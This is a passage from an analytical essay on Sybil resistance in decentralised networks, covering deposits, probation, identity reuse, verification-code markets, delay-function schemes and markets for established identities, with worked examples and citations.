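| 20 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Each additional unit of deposit requires 0.15 more pay as compensation, but it also reduces the required pay gap by 1.05. Since 95% of providers are in good standing at any time, the smaller gap saves the network about 1.00 per provider. Lower pay is therefore an expensive deterrent, because the network has to pay nearly everyone the higher rate so that the threat of losing it deters misconduct.

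Fewer audits would require higher pay. If the network halved its rate of random audits, Γ would double to 40 and, with a deposit of 10, average pay would have to rise from 23.5 to about 44. The network would save money only if an audit cost more than 41, about four times as much as the honest service it checks.

The best combination depends on how well audits work. Qazi expects a modest deposit to be enough for storage networks, where cryptographic proofs catch nearly all missing data. Wireless networks that rely on nearby devices to confirm coverage probably need both a deposit and a pay gap. Cheating is hardest to deter in networks that sell computing, such as running AI models, because the output of a cheap substitute may look like honest work. As *p* approaches η, the required deposit becomes impossibly large, and the network has to depend on the pay gap, which is a weaker deterrent for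 providers whose hardware has other uses.

### Does returning cost more than staying?

A provider who has failed an audit might return under a new name to escape probation. Qazi rules this out with the condition

κ_entry + λS + U_lock ≥ δ(V_G − V_P1).

Here κ_entry is the cost of setting up a new identity, and U_lock is the income the provider could have earned elsewhere while the old deposit is locked. V_G is the value of being in good standing, and V_P1 is the value of being on the lowest probation tier. The right-hand side is the benefit of escaping probation, which is 0.95 × 10.53 = 10 in the example. Since λS is also 10, the condition seems to hold even if new identities are free.

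The difficulty is that a provider who stays has to replace the confiscated deposit too:

| After a failed audit | Stay | Return under a new name |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit already lost | 10 | 10 |
| New deposit | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a new identity | 0 | κ_entry |
| Pay next period | 13.5 | 24.0 |

The provider loses λS whether or not it returns, so that loss can't discourage it from returning. In this example, U_lock doesn't help either, because the network has confiscated the whole old deposit, leaving nothing to lock. Returning is profitable whenever κ_entry is below 10.

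If the network confiscated only part of the deposit, returning under a new identity would cost slightly more than staying. Suppose it took half of a deposit of 20. A provider who returned would have to post a new deposit of 20 while waiting to get the other 10 back, whereas one who stayed would only need to add 10. At Qazi's 10% cost of capital, tying up the extra 10 would cost 1 per period. Some networks also let a provider who stays refill the deposit slowly, as Lido does by taking the missing amount from new rewards. Someone who returns needs the money sooner, but the total is the same.

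Cheap re-entry weakens the original deterrent, because a cheat will choose the less costly of probation and a new identity. The condition for honesty becomes

λS + min(δΦ, κ_entry) ≥ Γ.

If a new identity costs 2, a failed audit costs the provider only 12 instead of 20.

Providers are tempted to return under a new identity only because newcomers start in good standing. If newcomers instead start on the lowest probation tier, a provider who returns earns the same 13.5 next period as one who stays. The right-hand side of Qazi's condition is then zero, so re-entry isn't worthwhile even when identities are free.

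Honest newcomers then earn 10.53 less in their first period, which makes the pay gap a startup cost. In the example they can bear it, because pay on probation covers their costs and what they could earn elsewhere. But the arrangement also limits punishment when new identities are free, because an offender treated worse than a newcomer would switch to a new identity.

All of this assumes that each device has only one identity. Otherwise an operator could give one device two names and, after failing an audit under one, switch to the other. Qazi admits this assumption may be strong for some services, but says networks usually enforce it with keys built into the device or other proof of which machine is responding. Whoever issues those keys gains some control over who can join, as do the bodies that hand out internet addresses in Douceur's example.

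### Storj's withheld payments

Storj requires no deposit but withholds part of a new operator's revenue, on the schedule described earlier. According to Storj, operators must follow an exit procedure, which includes transferring their data before they leave, to get the last of it back. If they leave abruptly, they forfeit the money, and Storj uses it to repair the data. Withholding pay therefore gives honest operators a reason to behave well when they leave, which a fee or an unpaid startup period can't do.

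The amount at stake changes over time. If an operator earns a steady 100 per month, Storj has withheld 75 after one month, 225 after three and 450 after nine. It returns half in the sixteenth month, leaving 225.

Revenue usually grows over time, though, because a new disk starts empty. Suppose revenue is 10 in the first month and grows by 10 each month. Storj would withhold 180 in total and keep 90 after the partial refund, when the operator would be earning 160 a month. After two years, the 90 would be less than 40% of a month's revenue. These figures support the view of the forum user quoted earlier, who thought the loss of long-term income hurt more.

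The computing work for a new identity can take several hours or days, according to Storj's *Step 5. Create an Identity*, which recommends that people with slow machines create the identity on a faster one and transfer it. In the forum thread *Identity generation, token generation*, an operator reported in 2024 that creating ten identities on newer processors had taken between five seconds and 45 minutes each, and that most had taken under five minutes. The operator suggested raising the difficulty from 36 to 40. If each step doubles the average work, that would turn five minutes into 80. If the difficulty stays fixed, the work takes less time as computers improve, whereas the amount of pay withheld changes with what operators earn.

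New machines then go through vetting, which requires them to pass 100 audits and be at least 21 days old, according to *[Tutorial] Run your own satellite (part 11)*, another forum post. Users in *When will my node complete vetting?* say that new machines in the same block of 256 neighbouring internet addresses slow each other down, so four of them can each take four times as long, and that several machines in a block receive data no faster than one. An operator therefore gains little by splitting one disk among several names at the same address. Storj thus limits influence by address, even though its bans apply to names.

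### Filecoin's pledges and delayed rewards

Filecoin requires a deposit, called a pledge, for each unit of storage. Filecoin's *Miner Collaterals* explains that a provider's investment in machines isn't enough of a stake, because the network uses ordinary hardware that is cheap and easy to put to other uses. In Filecoin's example, a provider offering 100 tebibytes (roughly 110 terabytes) must pledge 640 FIL, at 0.20 FIL for each 32-gibibyte unit. Filecoin's *Block rewards* says that providers need at least 10 tebibytes to earn block rewards, the main payments that the network issues. That requires a pledge of 64 FIL at the same rate, so the deposit of about 4 FIL for a provider identity is a small part of what an honest newcomer must post.

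Part of the pledge equals 20 days of expected rewards. The rest is meant to keep about 30% of the circulating currency locked up, so that anyone trying to take over the network would have to buy a lot of that currency.

The network also delays rewards. Under the rules in Filecoin's *Crypto-economics*, providers receive 25% of each reward immediately and the other 75% in equal instalments over 180 days. After six months, a provider with steady earnings would be owed a little over two months' rewards. The network can confiscate these too, so it can require a smaller initial pledge. Filecoin considered paying nothing until a provider had kept the data for the whole agreed time. That would deter early departures more strongly, but providers need money to run their machines, and releasing large amounts of currency at once could disturb the market.

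Penalties depend on the fault. Filecoin's *Slashing* puts the fee for failing to prove storage at 3.51 days of expected rewards. Providers with a good history pay nothing for data that has only just become unavailable, and nobody pays if they recover it by the next check. According to Filecoin's *Sector Faults*, if the fault lasts more than 42 days in a row, the network removes the data from its records and charges a termination fee. These allowances reduce the cost of honest mistakes, but a cheat can also exploit them briefly.

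Since an upgrade in April 2025, the termination fee has been 8.5% of the initial pledge, with a few exceptions (Filecoin, 2025). For the provider with 640 FIL pledged, that is 54.4 FIL. The pledge is therefore a much weaker deterrent to abandoning data than its size suggests. In Qazi's model, a network should ask for a smaller deposit and confiscate all of it, because honest participants bear the cost of locking up S while cheats risk only λS. Filecoin has a reason to ask for more, because the locked currency is also meant to make a takeover expensive.

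According to Filecoin, lenders will supply most of a provider's pledge but require the provider to put up as much as 20%. A provider who could walk away from such a loan would risk at most 128 of the 640 FIL, and the lender would bear the rest of any loss. The lender would then have good reason to watch the provider or charge more interest.

A provider's penalties can also exceed the money it has locked with the network. The network collects the rest from the identity's later rewards. The provider can escape this debt by abandoning the identity, so the debt deters misconduct only up to the cost of starting again with a new one.

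### Splitting a deposit

If a network confiscates everything an offending identity has posted, an attacker can protect some of the money by posting it under another identity. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, give the example of an attacker with 200 ETH (Ethereum's currency) whose attack needs only 100. The attacker loses all 200 if it is posted under one identity, but by splitting it equally between two, the attacker can use one for the attack and keep the other's deposit.

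In restaking, a deposit already locked on Ethereum also serves as a guarantee of good behavior in other services, and the depositor earns additional pay. Participants who hold a large enough share of the deposits behind a service can attack it.

The obvious answer to the attack with 200 ETH is to confiscate only what the attack needed. Chitra and colleagues analyze two ways of doing this. Marginal slashing subtracts the unneeded surplus from each attacker's deposit and takes the remainder. Multiplicative slashing takes the same fraction from every attacker, set so that the total equals the amount needed. For a lone attacker who has 150 when the attack needs 100, the losses are:

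| Rule | One identity of 150 | 100 attacks, 50 stays out | Two identities of 75 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscate everything | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Marginal slashing | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Multiplicative slashing | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under marginal slashing, an attacker gains nothing by keeping part of the deposit out of the attack. But if both identities attack, each gets the full reduction of 50 and loses only 25. Multiplicative slashing removes this advantage, because losing two thirds of each deposit is the same as losing two thirds of their sum.

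Multiplicative slashing also deters participants from holding money back when they attack a single service and share the profit in proportion to their deposits, but it doesn't always do so in other cases. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both kinds of splitting in general. They also find that splitting reduces an attacker's payoff in random networks where all participants are alike, but can be profitable with as few as two different groups.

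Splitting service across identities matters less when the deposit and the penalty are both set per unit of service. A Filecoin provider with 100 tebibytes pledges the same total under one identity or ten, apart from a small deposit for each identity, and pays fees only on the missing data.

Demotion is different because it affects everything under an identity. Suppose an operator in Qazi's example runs ten machines, and demotion lowers the pay of every machine under the same identity. A single failed audit would cost the operator 105 in later pay if the machines shared one identity, but 10.5 if each had its own. The operator therefore has a reason to use ten identities even without planning to abandon any.

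## How can an attacker avoid paying the full cost for each identity?

The threat of a ban deters an attacker only if they have to spend K to replace a banned identity. Attackers can often replace one for much less than an honest newcomer would pay, and a designer who looks only at the official price may not notice.

### Sharing a phone number or an address

Many websites ask each new user for a phone number, assuming that someone who wants a hundred accounts will have to buy a hundred numbers. If one number can verify five accounts, twenty numbers are enough. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) call this saving "identity amortization". One resource supports several identities, so each identity costs less than the system assumes.

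Suppose that one resource costs K and can support *m* identities, and that each identity also has a cost *c* of its own, such as an email account. Somebody who buys a separate resource for each of *g* identities pays g(K + c). Somebody who fills each resource before buying the next pays

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. (In this formula *g* counts identities and K is the price of one resource, not the whole startup cost.) With K = 10, *m* = 5 and *c* = 1, twenty identities cost 220 without sharing and 60 with it. As the number of identities grows, the ratio between the two costs approaches (K + c)/(K/m + c), which is never more than *m*.

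Maleki and colleagues applied this to Google accounts, using prices from 2013–2014. Sellers charged $0.14 for a code that verified one account, while SIM cards bought in bulk cost between $0.14 and $0.42 each. Because 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts, they assumed that one SIM card can verify five. The email account and the test to keep out bots added $0.0057 per account.

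| Price of a SIM card | 60 accounts, one code each | 60 accounts on shared SIM cards | Cost overestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.14 | $8.74 | $2.02 | 4.3 |
| $0.42 | $8.74 | $5.38 | 1.6 |

These prices are too old to show what an attack costs today. Combining British and American code prices from 2024–2025 with the old SIM prices gives factors between 1.2 and 4.3. The earlier market fit the model, since finished accounts sold for less than it cost to verify an account with its own number.

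Limiting how many accounts can share a phone number can remove the attacker's saving without raising the price for someone who wants one account. At the higher SIM price, three codes cost as much as one SIM card, so sharing saves money only from the fourth account. With a limit of three accounts per number, the attacker's 60 accounts would again cost $8.74. Raising the price of a code by a cent would affect only honest users, because the attackers use SIM cards. At the lower SIM price, however, only a limit of one account per number would work, and that would inconvenience people with a good reason to keep several accounts.

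For someone replacing a banned account, the cost of one more account matters more than the average cost per account. An attacker whose SIM card still has room for another account pays $0.0057 for the replacement, about a twenty-sixth of the $0.1457 that an honest newcomer pays. Maleki and colleagues consider only identities that exist at the same time, not the reuse of a number after a ban. The limit on accounts per number has to include banned accounts, because a whitewasher needs only one live account at a time and could otherwise use the same number forever.

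Tor similarly limits how many relays can share an internet address. In 2023, the servers that decide which relays belong to the network raised this limit from two to four and then to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimated how much cheaper this made it to control a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. Each relay counts equally in this role, whatever its bandwidth. With 2,814 honest relays in early 2023, an attacker would need to add 938. This would require 469 addresses at two relays per address, but only 118 at eight.

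| Cost of an address, compared with running one relay | Fall in the cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| The same | 25% |
| 5 times as much | 54% |
| 20 times as much | 68% |

Across the ratios they tried of address cost to relay cost, from a quarter to 50, the modelled cost of the attack fell by between 8% and 72%. They found no documented figure for the real ratio, and the model doesn't show that anyone took advantage of the change. Tor also grew to about 4,300 of these directories by late August, so an attacker needed more relays. The attack would then have cost 16% more than in February if an address cost the same as running a relay, but still 28% less if an address cost five times as much. Tor raised the limit on relays per address partly because addresses had become scarce, but that scarcity was also why the limit had been most useful.

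### Preparing spare identities in advance

A startup period delays a banned operator who has to start over, but an operator who started another identity before the ban can return at once.

The problem is worst when newcomers only have to wait. Suppose the storage network from the earlier example barred new identities from participating for their first 15 periods. A banned operator who started again would lose a profit of 4 per period, which gives a K of 42.9 after discounting, just above the 42.1 needed to deter cheating. But an operator could register 100 keys on the first day at almost no cost, and they would all finish waiting together. Because the network catches half of cheaters each period, each identity would last for two periods of cheating on average, and all 100 would last for about 200. Each honest newcomer would still lose 42.9 by waiting.

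Making newcomers work is better, but it may not be enough. With five unpaid periods of work, an operator who starts again after a ban forgoes pay of 10 in each, which makes K 45.2. But an operator with a spare disk can put a second identity through the startup period while the first is still earning. No pay is lost, so the reserve identity costs only the work, at 6 per period. With δ = 0.95, a cost borne one period before the identity is used counts as 1/0.95 of the same cost at the time of use, a cost borne two periods before counts as 1/0.95², and so on. The total at the time of use is

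6 × (1/0.95 + 1/0.95² + … + 1/0.95⁵) = 6 × 5.85 = 35.1.

This is less than 42.1, so deterrence fails. The operator has a one-half chance of being banned next period, and the present value of the expected loss is now 0.95 × 0.5 × 35.1 = 16.7. Cheating brings in 20, for an average profit of 3.3.

This calculation counts the cost of a reserve only when the network catches the operator, but the operator must prepare the reserve beforehand whether or not they are caught. Cheating is still profitable when the full cost is counted in advance. An operator who prepares one reserve and then cheats in every period until caught can expect gains worth 38.1 when the cheating starts, by which time the reserve has cost 33.3. After the ban, the operator continues as a veteran under the second identity. Operators who already have a reserve are even harder to deter, because they have already spent the money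 and a ban only uses up the reserve.

A sixth unpaid period would restore deterrence by raising the cost of a reserve to 43.2, but it would also cost every honest newcomer another 7.7.

Stockpiling work-based identities depends on having idle equipment. If the operator had to take disk space away from paid work, each period of preparation would cost 10 in lost pay, and the reserve would cost 58.5, which is more than waiting for the ban and starting again. Storj's vetting by address also makes stockpiling harder, because an operator with many old disks but one internet connection can't get ten machines vetted as quickly as one.

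### Using faster machines

When the startup cost is a computational puzzle, the time it takes depends on the solver's hardware. Douceur objected that a puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues estimate that for puzzles based on the common hash function SHA-256, a high-end graphics card is about 3,500 times as fast as one core of an ordinary processor, and a machine built for Bitcoin mining is about 65 million times as fast. A puzzle that takes an honest newcomer's core two hours would take the graphics card about two seconds.

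A graphics card costs more to run than a core, so its cost advantage is smaller than its speed advantage. In the storage example, the startup cost must be at least 42.1 for the attacker and at most 80 for honest newcomers, so the puzzle fails if the attacker can solve it for about half of what honest people pay. If the attacker's card is 3,500 times as fast, the puzzle can deter them only if they pay over 1,800 times as much per hour as an honest operator. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it raises both costs in the same proportion.

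Designers can choose puzzles that need a lot of memory, which reduces the advantage of specialised machines, but an attacker can still solve many of them in parallel. Some attackers don't pay for their computers. *Identity Amortization* cites an analysis by Laurie and Clayton, who concluded that puzzles wouldn't stop spam because spammers could use other people's hacked machines. Any puzzle hard enough to deter the spammers would also have burdened people sending ordinary email.

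### Faking the work

An unpaid startup period costs an attacker very little if the attacker's own identities can buy or certify the work. Suppose a newcomer has to sell 100 units of service before earning any rewards. With the 5% network fee from the earlier self-dealing example, an attacker who buys the service through a second identity gets 95 back and completes the startup period for 5.

Certification is a harder problem, because in many networks only the two people involved know whether any work took place. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studies such networks, in which users report how much work others have done for them. Each user serves whoever has the highest score. Suppose Frank has worked for Erin, so her software gives some weight to his reports about others. Frank creates three new identities and reports that each has done 10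 units of work for him. Their scores rise, and Erin serves all three, although none has done any work.

Frank can repeat this without limit under any scoring method with the following properties:

- Scores don't depend on what people are called, or on the presence of users who have neither given nor received work.
- Nobody can gain by making a false report or by withholding a true one.
- Once Frank has done enough work for Erin, she will serve any number of strangers whom he truthfully reports as having worked for him.

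To prove this, suppose that *n* real strangers had each worked for Frank. By the last property, Erin would serve all of them. If Frank invents *n* identities and reports the same work, Erin sees the same records under different names, so she must serve these identities too. Frank did a fixed amount of real work to win her trust, but the service his identities receive grows with *n*.

The second property rules out the obvious fix of penalizing Frank for the people he vouches for. If reporting a stranger's work lowered his standing, he would stop reporting it, and honest newcomers would get no credit for working for him.

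Seuken and Parkes show that Erin can limit the damage by trusting Frank's reports less. Her software keeps a balance for him, which goes up when he works for her and down when she serves somebody because of his reports. Once the balance runs out, the software ignores his reports until he does more work. Frank's identities can still get work they haven't earned, but only a limited amount. This remaining loss is unavoidable because, if names and inactive users still don't affect the scores, a system can have any two of these features but not all three: no gain from misreporting, at least some trust in strangers based on another user's reports, and no gain from false identities.

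Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found an error in the 2011 version of Seuken and Parkes's impossibility proof. That version treated the attack as free, although Frank has to do real work for Erin before she trusts him. Once that work is counted, the attack has only a limited return. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Their 2014 proof counts the work, so it avoids the error.

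Stannat and colleagues then looked for the features that make the return unlimited. Frank can arrange his false identities side by side, each claiming to have worked for him, or in a chain, each claiming to have worked for the one before. If adding another identity doesn't reduce the credit the others receive, he can increase the total as much as he likes. BarterCast and NetFlow, two scoring methods for file-sharing networks, have this weakness with both arrangements.

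To limit the score an attacker can gain through extra identities, the system must give everyone who claims to have worked for the same user no more credit in total than one such person could receive. The total credit along a chain of reported work must also approach a fixed limit as the chain grows. A user may have a positive score only if such a chain leads back to the user who is deciding whom to serve. With some further conditions on how credit from several chains adds up, the attacker's total score is at most a fixed multiple of what their real work earned.

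This protection also disadvantages honest people. If ten newcomers really do work for Frank, they have to share the credit that one of them would have received alone. The protection is also limited, because a fixed multiple could be large. A system that let an attacker get back up to a hundred times what they put in would still be resistant under the definition that Stannat and colleagues use. Limiting scores may not limit what people can get with them, either. Under a personalised version of PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages, no score can exceed 1, but an attacker can still get unlimited work out of the network with a single false identity and very large invented transactions.

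Vouching is safer when the person who vouches is liable. In a credit network, somebody who vouches for a stranger promises to cover what the stranger consumes, so an attacker who vouches for a false identity must cover what that identity consumes. Seuken and Parkes point out that this requires people who already trust each other enough to extend credit. Other defences use the pattern of existing friendships to find false identities, assuming that few honest people have links to them. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edges of the network can defeat an important class of these methods. Most newcomers to a permissionless system also have no links to existing members.

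### Requiring new work in every period

A system doesn't have to rely on reports if anyone can check the work directly. *SybilControl* (2012) proposed an early scheme in which computers send each other hash puzzles along with the routine messages that show they are online, and avoid any neighbour that stops solving them. Each identity therefore has to keep solving puzzles to stay in the network. But one graphics card can solve as many hash puzzles as thousands of honest users' computers.

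In November 2026, Maleki and colleagues proposed a version that removes most of this advantage. At the start of each period, a public service publishes an unpredictable random number. Each identity combines this number with its public key and the period number, and uses the result as the input to a verifiable delay function, a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Extra processors can't speed up the calculation, but anyone can check the answer in a few hundredths of a second. Each identity must submit its signed answer to a public log before a common deadline.

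Let C(s,T) be the least that an attacker must spend to keep *s* identities active for T periods. The unit is what an honest participant spends to keep one identity active for one period. Maleki and colleagues prove that

C(s,T) ≥ sT/A,

where A is how many times faster the attacker's best hardware is than the slowest machine the system supports. The proof needs four conditions, and none of them follows from the other three:

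| Condition | What it requires | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Each calculation counts for one identity in one period | Use one calculation for every identity |
| Freshness | Nobody can start before the period begins | Do the work for any number of identities in advance on one processor |
| Shared deadline | Every identity must finish in the same short slot | Work through the identities one after another |
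| Sequential work that nobody can batch | Each calculation takes real processor time, which better hardware shortens only by a factor of A | Run thousands of identities on one fast machine |

If the slowest honest machine takes *t* seconds to do the calculation, the fastest hardware takes *t*/A. Keeping *s* identities active requires *s* separate calculations within the slot, which take at least *st*/A seconds of processor time. The slots of different periods don't overlap, so T periods take at least *sTt*/A seconds. Dividing by *t* gives the bound, *sT*/A.

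The deadline also limits how many identities an attacker can run at once. If the calculation takes an honest machine 10 seconds and a fast processor is seven times as fast (A = 7), that processor can finish seven calculations in a 10-second slot. An attacker who wants a million active identities therefore needs about 143,000 such processors running at once. Without freshness or a shared deadline, the attacker would have to do the same total work but could spread it out over time. With hourly periods and a slot of a few seconds, removing the deadline would let one processor maintain several hundred times as many identities.

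Maleki and colleagues tested the scheme on a 24-core laptop. In a two-second slot, exactly one identity per core stayed active, as long as there were at least as many identities as cores. When each identity only had to send a signed message to show it was still present, one core kept almost 80,000 active. Batching didn't help, since a core took 970 times as long to do the calculation for 1,000 identities as for one. The system also rejected all 25 attempts to cheat, which included guessing the random number in advance and reusing another identity's answer.

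The effect on an attacker's influence depends on the size of the network. With 10,000 honest participants and A = 7, the figures are:

| Requirement in each period | Attacker's hardware | Attacker's share of active identities |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | 1 core | 89% |
| Hash puzzle | 1 graphics card | 26% |
| Hash puzzle | 10 graphics cards | 78% |
| Sequential calculation | 1 core | 0.07% |
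| Sequential calculation | 100 cores | 6.5% |
| Sequential calculation | 1,000 cores | 41% |

How well this would hold up depends mainly on A. Maleki and colleagues estimate from public benchmarks that A is between 2 and 8 for ordinary processors, depending on the slowest machine the system has to support. They suggest about 28 for a specialised chip, but that is a guess based on a published design that nobody has built. They didn't test phones, and a system that admitted slow phones would have a higher A or make their owners compute for longer. The claim that nobody can batch the calculations has been proved only in an idealised model of the mathematics. Outside that model, the evidence for it is their experiments and the lack of any known attack.

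A fee in every period would also make the total cost proportional to *s* and T, regardless of the attacker's hardware. However, it would need a payment system, and an attacker with enough money could activate any number of identities at once. Calculations with a shared deadline also require the attacker to have enough processors to finish them all in time.

That is a useful protection when an attacker needs a large share of the identities, for example to dominate a committee chosen by lottery, but much less useful when a few are enough. The attack on Ethereum described earlier filled a victim's 25 connections, and with A = 7 an attacker could keep 25 identities active on four fast processors.

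### Banned identities under recurring work

Recurring work limits how many identities someone can keep active, but it does not by itself punish misconduct. If the network bans a key, its owner can generate another and spend the next period's 10 seconds on that one instead. The processor would have done the same work for the old key, so the replacement takes no extra computation and K is zero. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme doesn't detect which identities have the same owner or limit how many keys a person registers.

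A network could add a startup period by requiring, for example, 30 days of hourly calculations before it treats an identity as a veteran. An attacker could then no longer register 100 keys and wait, because each key would need its own calculation every hour. But with A = 7, a single fast processor could still produce seven veteran identities every month. At the cloud prices that Maleki and colleagues quote, the processor time would cost less than one cent per identity. The startup period would obstruct an attacker who needed thousands of identities, but would hardly obstruct one who gets banned once a month and wants a replacement ready.

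Requiring longer calculations would increase the processor time by the same proportion for everyone, so an honest participant with the slowest machine would still spend seven times as much of it on an identity as the attacker does. To deter an ordinary cheat, the network would do better to withhold pay from newcomers or require a deposit, and use the calculations to limit how many identities an attacker can stockpile.

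### Does a reusable resource make influence cheap?

An earlier paper from the same group, *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, May 2026), claims that much of this is impossible with the resources that most cryptocurrencies use. It considers resources, such as mining hardware and staked currency, that people can divide, reuse in later periods, and move between identities, in systems where influence depends only on the total amount someone has. Its main theorem is that no protocol based on such a resource can make the cost of influence grow in proportion to *sT*.

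The result depends on what counts as a cost. The paper defines the cost as the sum, over all periods, of the resource that the attacker has in use. If each unit of influence requires an amount *r*, then *s* units for *T* periods cost *srT*, which is proportional to *sT*. The proof instead counts the attacker's purchase once, for a cost of *sr* plus the expense of coordinating the identities. Divided by *sT*, this does shrink towards zero as *T* grows, but only because something bought once costs less per period the longer the buyer keeps it. Even by this measure, twice as much influence requires twice as much of the resource, so the proof doesn't support the paper's further statement that a fixed amount is enough for unlimited influence.

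The same inconsistency affects the paper's main numerical example. Lido's operators ran about 300,000 Ethereum validators in 2023, each with a stake of 32 ETH. Maleki and colleagues put the cost at 9.6 million ETH, however long the validators run. They compare this with a hypothetical resource that can't be reused, which would cost 9.6 billion ETH after four and a half days, far more ETH than exists. They get the larger figure by counting each validator's 32 ETH again in each of 1,000 short periods, but they count it only once for the smaller figure. Under the paper's definition, both costs would be 9.6 billion ETH.

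Counting the purchase once also leaves out the income the owners could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If they could earn 3% a year, a stake of 9.6 million ETH would cost them 288,000 ETH a year. Doubling either the stake or the time would double this cost, so it is proportional to *sT*.

A protocol's rules help determine whether a resource is reusable. Defining a reusable resource as one with no further cost after purchase would therefore make the theorem true but not very informative about what protocols can do. A network can charge a fee in every period, and the group concedes in its November paper that this produces the proportional cost. It can also make people renew whatever they used to join, such as a phone number. The May paper's own calculation shows that if a resource lasts for only *k* periods before it needs renewing, the cost grows in proportion to *sT/k*.

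The May paper puts mining hardware and staked currency in the same class, although a network can confiscate only the currency. For deterring misconduct, whether the owner keeps the resource after a ban matters more than its class.

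## What if established identities can be bought or rented?

Attackers who can't produce identities cheaply may be able to buy them from people who can. Suppose an identity that has already completed the startup period sells for a price P. A banned cheat who wants to carry on will pay K or P, whichever is lower, so cheating doesn't pay only if

g ≤ δ · p · min(K, P, V).

In the storage network from the earlier examples, cheating once brings in 20 and the network catches half of cheats, so a replacement identity has to cost at least g/(δp) = 42.1 to deter cheating. Five unpaid periods are enough, because they raise K to 45.2. But if a veteran identity sells for 30, the expected loss from a ban is only 0.95 × 0.5 × 30 = 14.25, and cheating brings an average profit of 5.75. Nine unpaid periods would raise K to 74.0 for honest newcomers, but a cheat could still buy a veteran identity for 30 if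 the price didn't change.

The price can be this low because sellers don't have to recover K. An operator who is leaving has already done the unpaid work and has no more use for the identity, so any price is better than nothing. If 4% of 1,000 operators leave each period, 40 veteran identities can come up for sale. A full-time cheat uses up one identity every two periods on average, so these would supply 80 full-time cheats. Operators with spare disks can also produce identities for sale at 35.1 each, the cost of a reserve in the last section. If enough operators can do this, the price can't stay far above 35.1.

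Honest buyers push up the price of veteran identities. A newcomer who buys one avoids the unpaid periods, so the identity is worth up to 45.2 to them. If as many people join as leave, and all the newcomers are willing to buy, they will bid the price up to what the specialists charge or, if there are no specialists, close to K. A trading ban that only honest people obey could therefore backfire by removing the buyers who compete with the cheats.

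### Names as assets

When a restaurant changes hands, the new owner may keep the name, and diners may not notice. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, which summarises the firm's record. Some owners are better than others, and clients can't see when a name changes hands. In the model, there is always an active market for names, but there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names.

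In the storage network, for example, an honest operator expects to earn 80 from a veteran identity but won't pay more than 45.2 for it, because earning one costs that much. A committed cheat who uses the identity until the network bans it can expect pay and gains worth 45.7, and so will also pay up to 45.2. A high price for a good record is therefore not evidence that the buyer is honest.

A market for identities can still reward sellers for good behavior. In the model in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a firm's name rises after the firm does good work and falls after it fails. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), young owners work hard because a good record will bring them more business, and owners about to retire work hard because it will bring them a better price for the name. The two incentives are equally strong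 in equilibrium, so owners don't slacken as retirement approaches.

The prospect of a sale can therefore deter a veteran in their last period, which a startup cost cannot do. In the storage network, an operator who cheats for 20 just before leaving has a one-half chance of losing the sale, so honesty is better if the identity would sell for more than about 40. That is close to the 42.1 needed to deter operators who stay. At a price of 45, the market deters leavers from cheating without undermining the startup cost. At 30, leavers gain by cheating, and operators who stay can replace a banned identity for less than the amount needed to deter them. The network also has to catch the cheating before the sale. If audits take a month to find missing files, a leaver can delete them, sell the identity while its record is still clean, and leave the buyer to face the ban.

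Economists disagree about whether clients should know when a name has been sold. Tadelis finds that telling them can make society worse off, and an earlier version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* warns that the market for names can collapse if sales become public. By contrast, Hakenes and Peitz (2004) find that when a firm's owner has to retire, customers see the change of owner and stay anyway, because loyal customers are worth most to a buyer who intends to treat them well. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds that names can keep their value when everyone sees the sale, and that competent firms can then distinguish themselves by buying good names.

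Other models give reason to doubt that trade in names is beneficial. Filipovich (2000) examines several economies in which buyers have imperfect information and finds that such trade doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), good owners are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but the trade lowers what a good reputation earns them while they are working. All of these are theoretical results about firms, and which one applies to a particular network depends on who buys. If most buyers are banned cheats, the damage they do outweighs the benefit of letting retiring operators sell at a good price.

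### What accounts sell for

The best current price data are for the phone codes that verify new accounts on large websites. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes openly. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the codes' prices daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, each average price gives more weight to vendors with more codes in stock.

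The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, a verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. But buyers can choose a cheaper country, because a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. Local numbers are more valuable on WhatsApp and Telegram, which show users' phone numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

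The listed price can be misleading because codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the first vendor's use of virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise.

A phone code provides only a new identity, but established accounts are also listed for sale. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024 for *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*. The median asking price was $157. Asking prices totaled over $64 million, although 345 accounts priced above $20,000 made up 59% of that.

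| Platform | Average price of a code for a new account | Median asking price of an established account | Median followers, where the seller stated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.10 | $17 | 3,077 |
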